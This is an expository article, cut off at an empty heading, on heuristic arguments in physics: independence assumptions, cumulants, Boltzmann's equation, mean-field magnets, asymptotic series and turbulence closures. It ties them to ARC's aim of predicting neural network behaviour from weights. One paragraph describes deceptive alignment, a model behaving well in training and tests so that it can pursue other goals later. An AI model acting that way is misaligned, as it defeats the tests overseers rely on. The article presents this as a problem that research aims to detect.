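# Heuristic arguments in physics and their formalization for AI alignment

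## What counts as a heuristic argument

A heuristic argument is a chain of reasoning that produces a number without rigorously justifying every step, and that can be revised when someone points out something it missed. Physicists routinely treat interacting parts as independent and keep only the largest terms, and their results are often close to what experiments measure. Mathematicians use similar arguments to guess facts about prime numbers long before anyone can prove them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, wants to turn this kind of reasoning into a formal tool that predicts what a neural network will do from its weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes.

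For example, a heuristic argument can estimate the chance that a random whole number is a multiple of both 4 and 6. One number in four is a multiple of 4, and one in six is a multiple of 6. Assuming these properties are independent, the chance is 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24. But among the numbers from 1 to 24, both 12 and 24 qualify, and the pattern repeats from there, so the true chance is 1/12, twice the estimate.

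The estimate failed because multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even, so the two conditions overlap. The corrected argument still multiplies probabilities, but it first accounts for this shared requirement. Half of all numbers are even. Among even numbers, half are multiples of 4 and a third are multiples of 6, and these two conditions are independent. The probability that a number meets both is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12.

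Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the first step the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how two events relate, one multiplies their probabilities and revises the answer if a connection turns up. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who calls this the "basic heuristic" and adds an "advanced" one for events with an obvious connection. The advanced heuristic presumes independence only after conditioning on whatever causes the connection, as in the example of even numbers above.

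Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the word more broadly in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), applying it to any numerical approximation "made without necessarily having a rigorous justification for it". The presumption of independence is the main example, but treating an unfamiliar distribution as a bell curve or replacing a complicated function with a simple polynomial also counts. A heuristic step can still have a proof, as the presumption about even numbers does. Christiano and colleagues also accept a different kind of informal argument as heuristic, such as doubting a theorem because it contains the constant 3.14158, which looks as though it ought to be π, but they did not set out to formalize that kind.

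### Proof, sampling and heuristic argument

Proof settles the divisibility question in two lines. A number is a multiple of both 4 and 6 exactly when it is a multiple of 12, and one number in twelve is a multiple of 12. The proof makes the answer certain and explains it. But a proof has to rule out every other correlation or coincidence, including those nobody has thought of, which is usually far harder than making a good estimate. If nobody finds a proof, the method gives no answer, and a program that checks proofs cannot output an estimate such as "probably about 1/12".

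Brute force can sometimes prove a statement that no one can prove by insight. To prove that a circuit with n yes-or-no inputs always outputs 1, one can try all 2ⁿ combinations of inputs. With 100 inputs, this takes about 10³⁰ trials, and even a complete list of the results would explain very little. Christiano and colleagues think such a proof replaces one surprising fact with an enormous number of small ones, each of which seems to hold by luck.

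Sampling, also called Monte Carlo, requires no insight into the problem. One can draw 10,000 whole numbers at random, count the multiples of both 4 and 6, and divide by 10,000. The typical error is about 0.003, so the result will be near 0.083, far enough from 1/24 (about 0.042) to rule it out. The person counting doesn't need to notice that multiples of 4 and multiples of 6 are all even. Random draws are very likely to be representative, so an overlooked connection cannot distort the answer, and Christiano and colleagues concede that a thousand samples which all agree are more convincing than a heuristic estimate.

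The error in sampling, though, shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many. Sampling is even less practical for rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ draws, a 78-digit number, while for many circuits a heuristic argument can do it with a short calculation. Sampling also doesn't explain its result, since it would give the same estimate for a deliberately unreadable version of the same program.

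Sampling assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) isolates this assumption with an example. Suppose a rough heuristic argument suggests that a program with n input bits outputs 0 on average. Someone then runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while an estimator that only deduces would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ. The deductive estimator counts the hundred observed outputs but keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest, because it has not yet found anything in the program's structure that links the tested inputs to the untested ones.

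This looks perverse, because the sampler would predict the next output better than the estimator. ARC replies that if the program really does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should change its answer when given that explanation. Sampling gives evidence that some reason exists but doesn't show what it is. The claim that a short explanation always exists is a conjecture, and much of ARC's programme depends on it.

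A heuristic argument immediately gives a best guess and a reason for it, usually with little effort, but nothing in the argument shows where it has gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with primes. A random number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both should be prime for about N/(ln N)² values of x up to N, and known corrections raise that estimate by only about 30%. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts just as many pairs of neighbouring primes, and infinitely many in total, with probability 1. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

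A heuristic probability of 1 can be wrong. Christiano and colleagues separate two sources of doubt: a stretch of numbers may happen to contain fewer primes than expected, or someone might later notice a connection that overturns the estimate. The stated probability does not cover the second, so how far to trust a heuristic argument depends partly on how hard people have looked for such connections.

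### Means, covariances and cumulants

We can quantify a missed connection. Let A equal 1 when a random whole number is a multiple of 4, and 0 otherwise. Let B equal 1 when the same number is a multiple of 6, and 0 otherwise.

The expectation of a quantity is its average, with each value weighted by its probability:

E[X] = Σ x · P(X = x)

Here E[A] = 1/4 and E[B] = 1/6. The variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average:

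Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²]

For A this comes to 3/16. The covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together:

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]

The product AB equals 1 only when both conditions hold, so E[AB] = 1/12 and the covariance of A and B is 1/12 − 1/24 = 1/24. In this notation the presumption of independence is the default estimate

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]

which sets the covariance to zero until someone finds a reason to do otherwise. In the divisibility example the covariance is the entire error.

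With three quantities, covariances may not be enough, and this is where cumulants come in. The first cumulant is the mean. The second is the covariance, or the variance when both quantities are the same. The third is whatever remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting everything that means and pairs can account for:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

Setting the third cumulant to zero lets us estimate probabilities for triples from what we know about pairs. For example, to estimate the probability that a number is a multiple of 4, 6 and 10, we start with 1/240, the value under independence. Each of the three covariance terms adds another 1/240, for a total of 4/240, or 1/60. This is exactly right, because the multiples of all three are the multiples of 60. For 6, 9 and 15, which share a factor of 3, independence gives 1/810 and the covariances raise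 this to 7/810. The correct value is 1/90, or 9/810, so the covariances correct most of the error, and the third cumulant is the remaining 2/810.

Three quantities can also be dependent when every pairwise covariance is zero. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each is scored as +1 or −1, and a third quantity is the product of the two scores. All three averages and all three covariances are zero, yet the product of the three quantities is always 1. The third cumulant is therefore 1, and an estimate built only from pairs misses it. Christiano and colleagues propose "no three-way interaction" as a reasonable default when only pairs are known, and the same for larger groups, but they say they do not think it is the right default in general.

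For one family of distributions the default is exact. A Gaussian, or normal distribution, is the familiar bell curve, and its mean μ and variance σ² determine it completely. The reason it has no higher cumulants is that the cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ of a single quantity are the coefficients in a series:

ln E[eᵗˣ] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + …

For a Gaussian, the left-hand side is μt + σ²t²/2, with no terms in t³ or higher powers. The same holds for several jointly Gaussian quantities. Third and higher cumulants therefore measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way.

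### The networks, and the worry about them

The "MLPs" in that title are multilayer perceptrons, among the simplest neural networks. An MLP takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a grid of weights (a matrix), applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and repeats. With two hidden layers, and leaving out some optional constants, the formula is

M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x))

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A neuron with weights 2 and −1 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 5 and passes that on. Given 1 and 3 it computes −1 and passes on 0.

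This small nonlinearity makes averages hard to calculate. The average output of a matrix multiplication is just the matrix times the average input, but the average input to a ReLU doesn't determine its average output. For example, a quantity that is always 0 and one that is +1 or −1 with equal odds both average 0, but after ReLU the first still averages 0 and the second averages 1/2. Predicting a layer's average output therefore requires knowing something about the spread and shape of the input distribution, which cumulants record compactly.

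Sampling avoids the problem by running the network on random inputs. Estimating the average output with a squared error of about ε² takes about 1/ε² runs, so an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000. In a network of width n (n neurons in each layer), each run requires around n² multiplications per layer.

A presumption that is safe for a randomly initialized network may fail badly for a trained one. Wu and colleagues initialize the network by drawing every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The factor of 2 makes up for ReLU, which zeroes about half its inputs, and keeps the signal from fading or exploding across layers. Training then changes the weights in many small steps that reduce the network's error. The weights are no longer independent draws, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that particular higher-order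 departures from a Gaussian can become much more important.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it aims to train models to be helpful and honest, and worries that powerful models might otherwise try to manipulate and deceive people. Deceptive alignment is an especially difficult form of the problem, in which a model behaves well during training and testing because doing so serves other goals, which it would pursue later. Tests only sample a model's behaviour, and a deceptively aligned model would behave differently outside them. ARC's researchers hope that an estimate deduced from the model's weights could expose the deception even if the model looked harmless on every training input.

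## Treating interacting particles as independent

Physicists relied on the presumption of independence long before it had that name. Two classic cases are Ludwig Boltzmann's 1872 theory of gases and the mean-field theory of magnets. In both systems the parts influence one another, and we now know a good deal about the errors that result from ignoring this.

### Boltzmann's molecular chaos

Boltzmann wanted to predict how a thin gas changes over time without following every molecule. The standard simplified gas contains N identical hard spheres of diameter ε, which move in straight lines until two of them touch and then bounce apart without losing energy. A function f(x, v, t) gives the density of particles at position x with velocity v at time t. Between collisions, f changes only because the particles drift. The effect of collisions is harder to calculate because their rate depends on how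 often two particles with given velocities are next to each other, which f alone doesn't determine.

The missing information is in the two-particle distribution f₂. But the exact equation for f₂ contains the three-particle distribution f₃, the equation for f₃ contains f₄, and so on, as Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*. Solving all of these equations is as hard as following every particle.

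Boltzmann cut the chain at its first link. For two particles at the same place that are about to collide, with velocities v and w, he assumed

f₂(v, w) = f(v) f(w)

This is molecular chaos, the presumption of independence applied to velocities. Physicists call an assumption that cuts off such a chain a closure. Substituting the product into the exact equation gives the Boltzmann equation, here in units that set the overall collision rate to 1:

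∂f/∂t + v·∇f = ∫∫ [f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w)] ((v − w)·ω)₊ dω dw

The left side describes drift. On the right, f(v)f(w) counts collisions that change a particle's velocity from v to something else, and f(v′)f(w′) counts collisions between particles with velocities v′ and w′ that leave one of them with velocity v. The direction ω joins the two centres at contact, and the last factor accounts for particles colliding more often when they approach each other faster. The equation contains only f, so it no longer depends on the rest of the chain.

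The same assumption also gives the gas a direction in time. Boltzmann defined a quantity H, the integral of f ln f over all positions and velocities. His equation implies that H changes at the rate

dH/dt = −¼ ∫ (a − b) ln(a/b) × (collision factor)

where a = f(v′)f(w′) and b = f(v)f(w), and the integral runs over all possible collisions. The product (a − b) ln(a/b) is never negative. If a is 3 and b is 2, both factors are positive, and if we swap the numbers, both are negative. H can therefore only fall or stay constant, and the entropy, which is −H, can only rise or stay constant. For a gas that is the same everywhere, the rise stops when a equals b for every collision, which happens only when the velocities follow a bell curve.

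### Loschmidt's objection

In 1876 Josef Loschmidt raised the most famous objection to this theory. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time. Suppose the entropy of a gas has been rising for a minute, and we then reverse every velocity exactly. The particles retrace their paths, so the entropy falls for the next minute, but Boltzmann's equation predicts that it will rise. The growth of entropy therefore can't follow from Newton's laws alone.

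Loschmidt was right about that, and the extra assumption is molecular chaos. Boltzmann assumed that particles are independent just before they collide, but not just after. If we instead assume independence just after collisions, the collision term changes sign and entropy falls. Reversing the velocities turns pairs that have just collided into pairs that are about to collide. Their velocities are correlated in exactly the way needed to undo the earlier collisions, so molecular chaos is false for the reversed gas and Boltzmann's equation doesn't apply to it.

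Boltzmann himself replied that, of the many microscopic arrangements of particles that look the same from outside, only a tiny minority have the precise correlations that make entropy fall. Bodineau and colleagues interpret the growth of entropy as a measure of how much microscopic information we discard when we describe the gas by f alone. The particles still have the correlations that could run the gas backwards, but f doesn't include them.

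### What mathematicians later proved

This reply is incomplete because even if the particles start out independent, collisions create correlations that might spoil the assumption for later collisions. To state the problem precisely, the mathematician Harold Grad let N grow and ε shrink while keeping Nε² fixed. Each particle then still collides about once per unit of time, but the spheres fill a shrinking fraction of the space. With ε = 0.001 and a million particles in a box of volume 1, that fraction is only about 0.05%.

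Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that, in this limit, particles that start out independent stay independent for a short time, and that f follows Boltzmann's equation. Independence therefore has to be assumed only at the start. Lanford's method sums over all the possible collision histories of a particle. The bound on histories with m collisions grows roughly like (Ct)ᵐ for some constant C, so the sum converges only when t is small, which limits the proof to short times (Pulvirenti and Simonella, 2026, *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems*). The proof covers only a fraction of the average time to a particle's first collision, according to Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Texier in *From Newton to Boltzmann*. In ordinary air that is less than a billionth of a second.

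Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed this limit in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024). Kenig states their theorem in *On particles and waves* (2026), a tribute to Deng. For any group of up to log(1/ε) particles, the total difference between the group's true distribution and a product of solutions of Boltzmann's equation is at most ε^θ for some fixed θ > 0, so it vanishes as ε shrinks.

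The theorem assumes hard spheres, a random start in which the particles are independent except that they can't overlap, and Grad's limit of a very thin gas. It also assumes that Boltzmann's equation has a smooth solution, with few very fast particles, throughout the period in question. This last condition is restrictive because mathematicians can guarantee long-lived, unique solutions only in special settings, such as a gas that starts close to equilibrium.

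The proof works by keeping track of the correlations that Boltzmann neglected. Deng, Hani and Ma divided time into short steps. At each step they separated the distribution of a group of particles into a product and a set of corrections, the first two of which are

E₂ = f₂ − f₁f₁

E₃ = f₃ − (three terms of the form f₂f₁) + 2f₁f₁f₁

These are the covariance and the third cumulant, written for densities of particles. The problematic contributions come from histories with loops, in which two particles meet, separate and later meet again, perhaps after colliding with others in between. For two particles to meet again, their paths must line up very precisely. The hardest part of the proof shows that a history with many loops is less likely by a factor of roughly ε^γ per loop, with γ positive. Each loop also increases the number of histories to add up, but only by a power of log(1/ε). As ε shrinks,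 the decrease in probability outweighs the increase in the number of histories, so the corrections vanish.

Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, then treated a periodic box, where a particle that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side and may collide with the same particles repeatedly. By also letting the collision rate grow, they derived two standard descriptions of fluids, the compressible Euler and incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations. David Hilbert had called for a derivation of this kind in his sixth problem in 1900. The collision rate can grow only extremely slowly, though, because it has to stay well below the square root of log|log ε|, which is only about 2.3 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

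The resulting fluid is therefore a very thin gas. Pulvirenti and Simonella call the result a landmark, but they note that its Euler equations contain the pressure law of a perfect gas. In a real fluid, the pressure also depends on the forces between molecules. Nobody has derived the equations for real fluids directly from Newton's laws, except in versions that add random noise to the particles' motion. Shan Gao's *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that molecular chaos fails in dense fluids and concludes that Hilbert's problem is unresolved for liquids. The objection is fair about the theorem's scope, but it doesn't show an error in the proof, since Deng, Hani and Ma claimed only to derive the fluid equations through Boltzmann's equation.

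Later papers extend the result to other systems. *A Periodic Long-Time Boltzmann–Grad Limit in Every Fixed Dimension d≥4* (2026) treats periodic boxes in higher dimensions. Deng, Jiang and Wu replace hard spheres with particles that repel each other over a short distance, so that three or more can interact at once, in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (2026). They also describe an OpenAI preprint from October 2026 that allows some attraction between particles in three dimensions but doesn't show how fast the error shrinks. The problem is still open for forces without a fixed range, which are more realistic.

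### Mean-field theory of a magnet

Two particles that collide in a thin gas rarely meet again, but each atom in a magnet keeps the same few neighbours, so the correlations that the independence assumption neglects persist there.

The Ising model simplifies a magnet to a lattice in which each site has a spin s of +1 or −1. Two neighbouring spins contribute −J to the energy if they agree and +J if they disagree, so agreement lowers the energy. An arrangement with total energy E has probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At high temperatures the average spin m is zero. In two or more dimensions, most spins settle into the same direction below a critical temperature, which makes the lattice magnetic. Mean-field theory gives a quick estimate of the critical temperature.

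Consider one spin with z neighbours. If the neighbours add up to S, the energy is −JS when the spin is +1 and +JS when it is −1. S fluctuates, but mean-field theory replaces it with its average, zm. The probabilities of +1 and −1 are then proportional to e^a and e^(−a), with a = zJm/kT, and the average spin is

(e^a − e^(−a)) / (e^a + e^(−a)) = tanh(a)

Since all the spins are alike, this average must itself equal m:

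m = tanh(zJm/kT)

To see what this leaves out, write the product of two neighbouring spins as

s₁s₂ = m s₁ + m s₂ − m² + (s₁ − m)(s₂ − m)

Mean-field theory drops the last term, whose average is the covariance of the two spins.

The equation for m always has the solution m = 0. The curve tanh(x) starts with slope 1 and then flattens, so other solutions exist only when zJ/kT is greater than 1. The predicted critical temperature is therefore

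kT = zJ

On a square lattice, where each spin has four neighbours, mean-field theory predicts a critical temperature of kT = 4J. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 gives 2.269J. At kT = 3J, between these two values, mean-field theory predicts strong magnetization (m ≈ 0.78), but the true value of m is zero. On a cubic lattice, with six neighbours, the predicted critical temperature is 6J and the true value is about 4.51J.

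In one dimension, the theory predicts a transition at 2J, but a chain of spins has no magnetic phase at any temperature above zero. Flipping every spin to the right of some point breaks the agreement between only one pair of neighbors and raises the energy by 2J, however long the chain is. A chain of N spins has about N places where this can happen, so in a long enough chain such breaks are bound to occur, and they destroy the shared direction.

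### Putting one correlation back

Hans Bethe's approximation of 1935 treats the interaction between a spin and its neighbour exactly and uses averages only for the spins beyond them. Let h be the influence of one neighbour on a spin, measured in units of kT. That neighbour has z − 1 other neighbours, which together exert an influence of (z − 1)h on it. Adding up the neighbour's two possible states gives

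tanh(h) = tanh(J/kT) · tanh((z − 1)h)

For small h we can replace tanh(h) with h and tanh((z − 1)h) with (z − 1)h. A non-zero solution then first appears when

(z − 1) tanh(J/kT) = 1

For the square lattice, tanh(J/kT) must be 1/3, which gives kT = 2.885J. This removes almost two thirds of the mean-field error. For the chain, tanh(J/kT) would have to be 1, which is impossible at any temperature above zero, so the false transition disappears.

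| Lattice | Neighbours | Mean-field kT/J | Bethe kT/J | True kT/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 | no transition | no transition |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 2.885 | 2.269 |
| Cubic | 6 | 6 | 4.933 | about 4.51 |
| Four-dimensional | 8 | 8 | 6.952 | about 6.68 |
| Five-dimensional | 10 | 10 | 8.963 | about 8.78 |

A neighbour tends to point up partly because the original spin points up. Mean-field theory treats this as independent support for the original spin, so it overestimates the magnet's stability. Bethe's approximation is more accurate because it avoids this double counting, which is why z − 1 appears in place of z. Conditioning on even numbers corrected the divisibility estimate in the same way.

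The remaining error comes from loops. Bethe's approximation is exact on a tree, where only one path connects any two spins. On a square lattice, two neighbours of the same spin can also influence each other through the fourth corner of a square. Repeated collisions cause the same kind of error in a gas. They become negligible in Grad's limit, but a square lattice has the same loops at any size.

### When neglecting correlations is safe

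In the table, mean-field theory becomes more accurate as the number of neighbours grows. The true critical temperature is 57% of the mean-field value on the square lattice, 75% on the cubic lattice and 88% in five dimensions. One reason is that a sum of many spins fluctuates less relative to its average. If the average spin is 0.5 and the spins are independent, four neighbours add up to 2 with a typical fluctuation of 1.7, while a hundred add up to 50 with a typical fluctuation of 8.7. Each neighbour also matters less. At the true critical temperature, the average product of two neighbouring spins is about 0.71 on the square lattice but only 0.33 on the cubic one, while mean-field theory sets it to zero in both cases. If every spin interacts equally weakly with every other, the theory becomes exact as the number of spins grows. Mean-field theories of wide neural networks rely on a similar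 limit, since each neuron receives many small inputs.

Near a critical point, however, small correlations between neighbours add up over long distances. We can use mean-field theory to check whether its own assumption holds there. Let t be the fractional distance from the critical temperature, so that t = 0.01 means 1% below it. The theory predicts that m² shrinks in proportion to t, and that spins fluctuate together over regions of width about t^(−1/2). In d dimensions, the squared fluctuation of the average spin in such a region is proportional to t^(d/2 − 1). Dividing this by m² gives

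(fluctuation)² / m² ∝ t^((d − 4)/2)

Above four dimensions, this ratio goes to zero at the critical point, so the assumption is safe. Below four, it grows without limit, and the fluctuations left out of the theory become larger than the magnetization it predicts. Physicists call this test the Ginzburg criterion.

The exact solution in two dimensions confirms the failure. Mean-field theory predicts that m shrinks like t^(1/2) as the temperature approaches the critical point from below, but the true exponent is 1/8, so the magnetization drops much more suddenly. At 1% below the critical temperature, mean-field theory gives m ≈ 0.17 and the exact solution gives 0.69, even when we measure each from its own critical temperature.

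Bethe's approximation moves the critical temperature much closer to the true value, but its exponent is still 1/2. The exponent stays at 1/2 if we treat any larger cluster of fixed size exactly and average over the rest, because close enough to the critical point the correlations extend far beyond the cluster. To get the exponent right, physicists needed renormalization, which accounts for correlations one length scale at a time.

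## Adding corrections in order of size

Bethe improved on mean-field theory by putting one correlation back. Perturbation theory is a more general way to improve a first estimate. Physicists start from a similar problem they can solve exactly, treat the difference between the two problems as small, and add corrections in powers of that difference. The resulting sum is called a perturbation series. The first few corrections usually help, but adding more can make the answer worse.

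### A series that improves and then fails

A single integral is enough to show the problem:

Z(g) = ∫ exp(−x²/2 − gx⁴) dx

The integral runs over all real x, and g is a small positive number. When g is zero, the integrand is a bell curve and the integral is √(2π). To correct for g, we expand exp(−gx⁴) as 1 − gx⁴ + g²x⁸/2 − … and average each term over the bell curve. The averages of x⁴, x⁸ and x¹² are 3, 105 and 10,395, so

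Z(g)/√(2π) = 1 − 3g + 52.5g² − 1732.5g³ + …

This integral also has an exact formula, so *A Deal with the Devil* (Remez and Goldstein, 2018) uses it as a test case. At g = 0.01, the exact value of the ratio is 0.97405.

| Order | Size of last term | Sum so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00000 | +0.02595 |
| 1 | 0.03000 | 0.97000 | −0.00405 |
| 2 | 0.00525 | 0.97525 | +0.00120 |
| 4 | 0.00084 | 0.97436 | +0.00031 |
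| 6 | 0.00044 | 0.97426 | +0.00021 |
| 7 | 0.00042 | 0.97383 | −0.00022 |
| 10 | 0.00088 | 0.97458 | +0.00053 |
| 20 | 3.28 | 3.45 | +2.48 |

The terms shrink up to the seventh order and then grow. Stopping at the sixth gives the best answer, with an error of about 0.0002, and adding further terms makes the answer worse. A series like this is called asymptotic. If we fix the number of terms and shrink g, the sum becomes as accurate as we like, but if we fix g and keep adding terms, it diverges.

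Each term is roughly 16gn times the one before it, where n is the order, so the terms start growing near n = 1/(16g). The smallest achievable error is within a modest factor of e^(−1/(16g)). At g = 0.001 we can add about sixty terms and get an error below 10⁻²⁸. At g = 0.1 the second correction is larger than the first, and no partial sum comes within 0.14 of the true value, 0.858.

The expansion of exp(−gx⁴) converges at every x, but large values of x need many terms. At x = 10 and g = 0.01, the terms grow to about 10⁴² in magnitude before they start to shrink. Integrating term by term covers every x, so any fixed number of terms gives a very bad approximation when x is large enough.

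Reversing the sign of g gives a quicker proof of divergence. A power series that converges at some positive g also converges at negative values of smaller magnitude. But when g is negative, exp(−x²/2 − gx⁴) grows without limit as x increases, so the integral is infinite. Every term of the series is also positive when g is negative, so a finite sum would imply a finite integral. The series therefore converges only at g = 0.

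The calculation can still work from a different starting point. Moshe Schwartz and Sam Edwards introduced a method that starts from a narrower bell curve, exp(−Gx²/2), and treats everything else as the correction. G increases with the number of terms. At g = 0.1, where the ordinary series is useless, this method gives 0.845 at first order and 0.8566 at second order; the exact value is 0.8576. Remez and Goldstein proved that the method converges exponentially fast for every positive g if G increases quickly enough.

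### Dyson's argument and the electron

Quantum electrodynamics (QED) is the theory of light and electrically charged particles. Physicists calculate its predictions as series in α, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of the electric force. Freeman Dyson, one of the theory's founders, had hoped that these series would converge and give the theory a precise mathematical meaning. In 1952 he used the same change of sign to argue that they diverge.

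If a series in α converged for positive α, it would also give sensible results for slightly negative α. When α is negative, like charges attract and opposite charges repel. Empty space could then turn into N electrons gathered in one place and N positrons, their antiparticles, in another. Creating these particles takes energy proportional to N, but the attraction within each group releases energy proportional to N². For large enough N, the total energy is negative, and it keeps falling without limit as N grows. As *Theoretical uncertainties on QCD computations and the divergence of the perturbative expansion* (2015) explains, quantum tunnelling gives empty space a nonzero chance of ending up in such a state. The theory therefore makes no sense for negative α, so the series cannot converge for positive α either.

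*Multiloop Information from the QED Effective Lagrangian* points out that this is a physical argument, not a proof. But at about the same time, Hurst and Thirring showed by explicit calculation that the series for a simpler quantum field theory diverges. Dyson later wrote that his programme "came to an ignominious end" (quoted in *From Many Models to ONE THEORY*, 2025).

The divergence has had no practical effect so far. In Dyson's imaginary world, the energy released exceeds the energy needed to create the particles once N is around 1/α, or 137. By this rough estimate, the terms should keep shrinking until somewhere near the 137th order, and physicists have calculated only five orders.

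Those five terms give a very accurate value for the electron's magnetic moment, its strength as a magnet. In natural units, Paul Dirac's equation for the electron predicts a strength of exactly 1, and QED adds a small correction, a. Julian Schwinger calculated the first term of a, α/2π, in 1948. *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments* (Wittig, 2025) lists the contributions since then. Each diagram in the table stands for an integral that someone has to evaluate.

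| Order in α | Diagrams | Contribution to a, in units of 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,161,409,731.859 |
| 2 | 7 | −1,772,302.246 |
| 3 | 72 | 14,804.110 |
| 4 | 891 | −55.641 |
| 5 | 12,672 | 0.398 |

The total is 1,159,652,178.48, and the measured value is 1,159,652,180.59 ± 0.13. Most of the difference comes from the strong and weak nuclear forces, which the table leaves out.

The main obstacle to a sharper test is that measurements of α disagree. Measurements on rubidium atoms give 1/α = 137.0359992052, while those on caesium atoms give 137.035999045, a difference of 5.5 standard deviations. The two values lead to different predictions for the electron's magnetic moment, so Gabrielse and Venanzoni (2025), in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, say only that theory and experiment agree to about 0.7 × 10⁻¹², half the gap between the predictions. The conflict was still unresolved in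 August 2026, when the *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) proposed measuring α independently with strontium and ytterbium.

The fifth-order term was in dispute for some years. Volkov recalculated part of it, and his result differed from an earlier team's by five standard deviations. The earlier team compared the two calculations diagram by diagram and found 98 integrals that they had estimated with too few random samples. After they corrected these, the results agreed.

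Dyson lived to see much of this progress. According to Gabrielse and Venanzoni, he wrote to Gabrielse that he was profoundly surprised by how precise the theory's predictions had become.

### When a closure produces negative energy

Perturbation theory needs a small quantity to expand in. Strong turbulence has no obvious one, so physicists tried to simplify its statistics by keeping the low-order cumulants and dropping the high-order ones.

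A single changing quantity shows why they had to drop something. Suppose x starts at a random value and then changes at the rate dx/dt = −x². Its mean κ₁, variance κ₂ and third cumulant κ₃ obey

dκ₁/dt = −κ₁² − κ₂

dκ₂/dt = −4κ₁κ₂ − 2κ₃

dκ₃/dt = −6κ₁κ₃ − 6κ₂² − 3κ₄

Each equation contains the next cumulant, so the list of equations never ends. This is the closure problem, which Boltzmann also faced with his chain of equations. The equation for a fluid's velocity also contains a squared term, because a moving fluid carries its own motion along.

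Boltzmann closed his chain by ignoring correlations between pairs. In turbulence that would remove the main effect. The third cumulants of the velocity describe how energy passes from large eddies to small ones, so a useful theory has to keep them. Millionshchikov proposed in 1941 to set the fourth cumulants to zero instead. For velocities u₁ to u₄ at four points, each with mean zero, this gives

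E[u₁u₂u₃u₄] = E[u₁u₂]E[u₃u₄] + E[u₁u₃]E[u₂u₄] + E[u₁u₄]E[u₂u₃]

The formula is exact for Gaussian velocities. Physicists call the approximation quasi-normal because it sets the fourth cumulants to zero, as in a Gaussian distribution, but allows the third to be nonzero. Proudman and Reid, and separately Tatsumi, developed it into a theory of turbulence in the 1950s, as *Investigation of the transfer and dissipation of energy in isotropic turbulence* (2013) recounts.

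In the 1960s researchers found that the closed equations could predict negative energy for eddies of some sizes, which is impossible because kinetic energy is an average of squared velocities. According to *Turbulence and turbulent pattern formation in a minimal model for active fluids* (2017), neglecting the fourth cumulants made the predicted transfer of energy too large. The third cumulants kept growing instead of leveling off as they do in experiments, so the equations removed more energy from some eddies than those eddies had.

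A simple distribution shows how dropping a cumulant can do this. Take a random waiting time with average 1, such as the wait for the next radioactive decay, and let y be the difference between the wait and its average. The second, third and fourth cumulants of y are 1, 2 and 6. Now keep the first two of these numbers but set the fourth cumulant to zero, which changes E[y⁴] from 9 to 3. Then

E[(y² − 2y − 1)²] = E[y⁴] − 4E[y³] + 2E[y²] + 1 = 3 − 8 + 2 + 1 = −2

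The average of a square has come out negative, so no distribution has these cumulants. With a variance of 1 and a fourth cumulant of zero, the third cumulant can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. Józef Marcinkiewicz proved more generally in 1939 that a distribution with any non-zero cumulant beyond the second has infinitely many. So if we keep a few cumulants past the second order and drop the rest, the ones we keep never describe a complete distribution. They can still give good estimates, including in the later algorithms that carry cumulants through neural networks, but in turbulence the inconsistency grew until the equations became useless.

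Steven Orszag repaired the closure in 1970 with two changes. He first added a damping term that makes each third cumulant decay at a rate μ, to stand in for the missing fourth cumulants. This limits the growth of the third cumulants but doesn't guarantee that energies stay positive. He then removed most of the equations' memory, so that energy transfer depends on the current energies and not on their history. This second change ensures that no energy becomes negative, as *How Does Radio AGN Feedback Feed Back?* (2010) explains in applying the theory to gas around galaxies.

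The repair uses knowledge from outside the calculation. The damping rate contains an empirical parameter, and *Statistical Dynamics and Subgrid Modelling of Turbulence* (2024) notes that its form was chosen to match how energy was already known to vary with eddy size. The closure therefore doesn't independently predict that pattern. According to *Cascades and transitions in turbulent flows* (2018), it also can't produce intermittency, the rare and violent bursts typical of real turbulence, because it still assumes nearly Gaussian statistics. Researchers are still looking for better closures, as *Two-point Turbulence Closures in Physical Space* (2025) shows.

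### Averaging out the small scales

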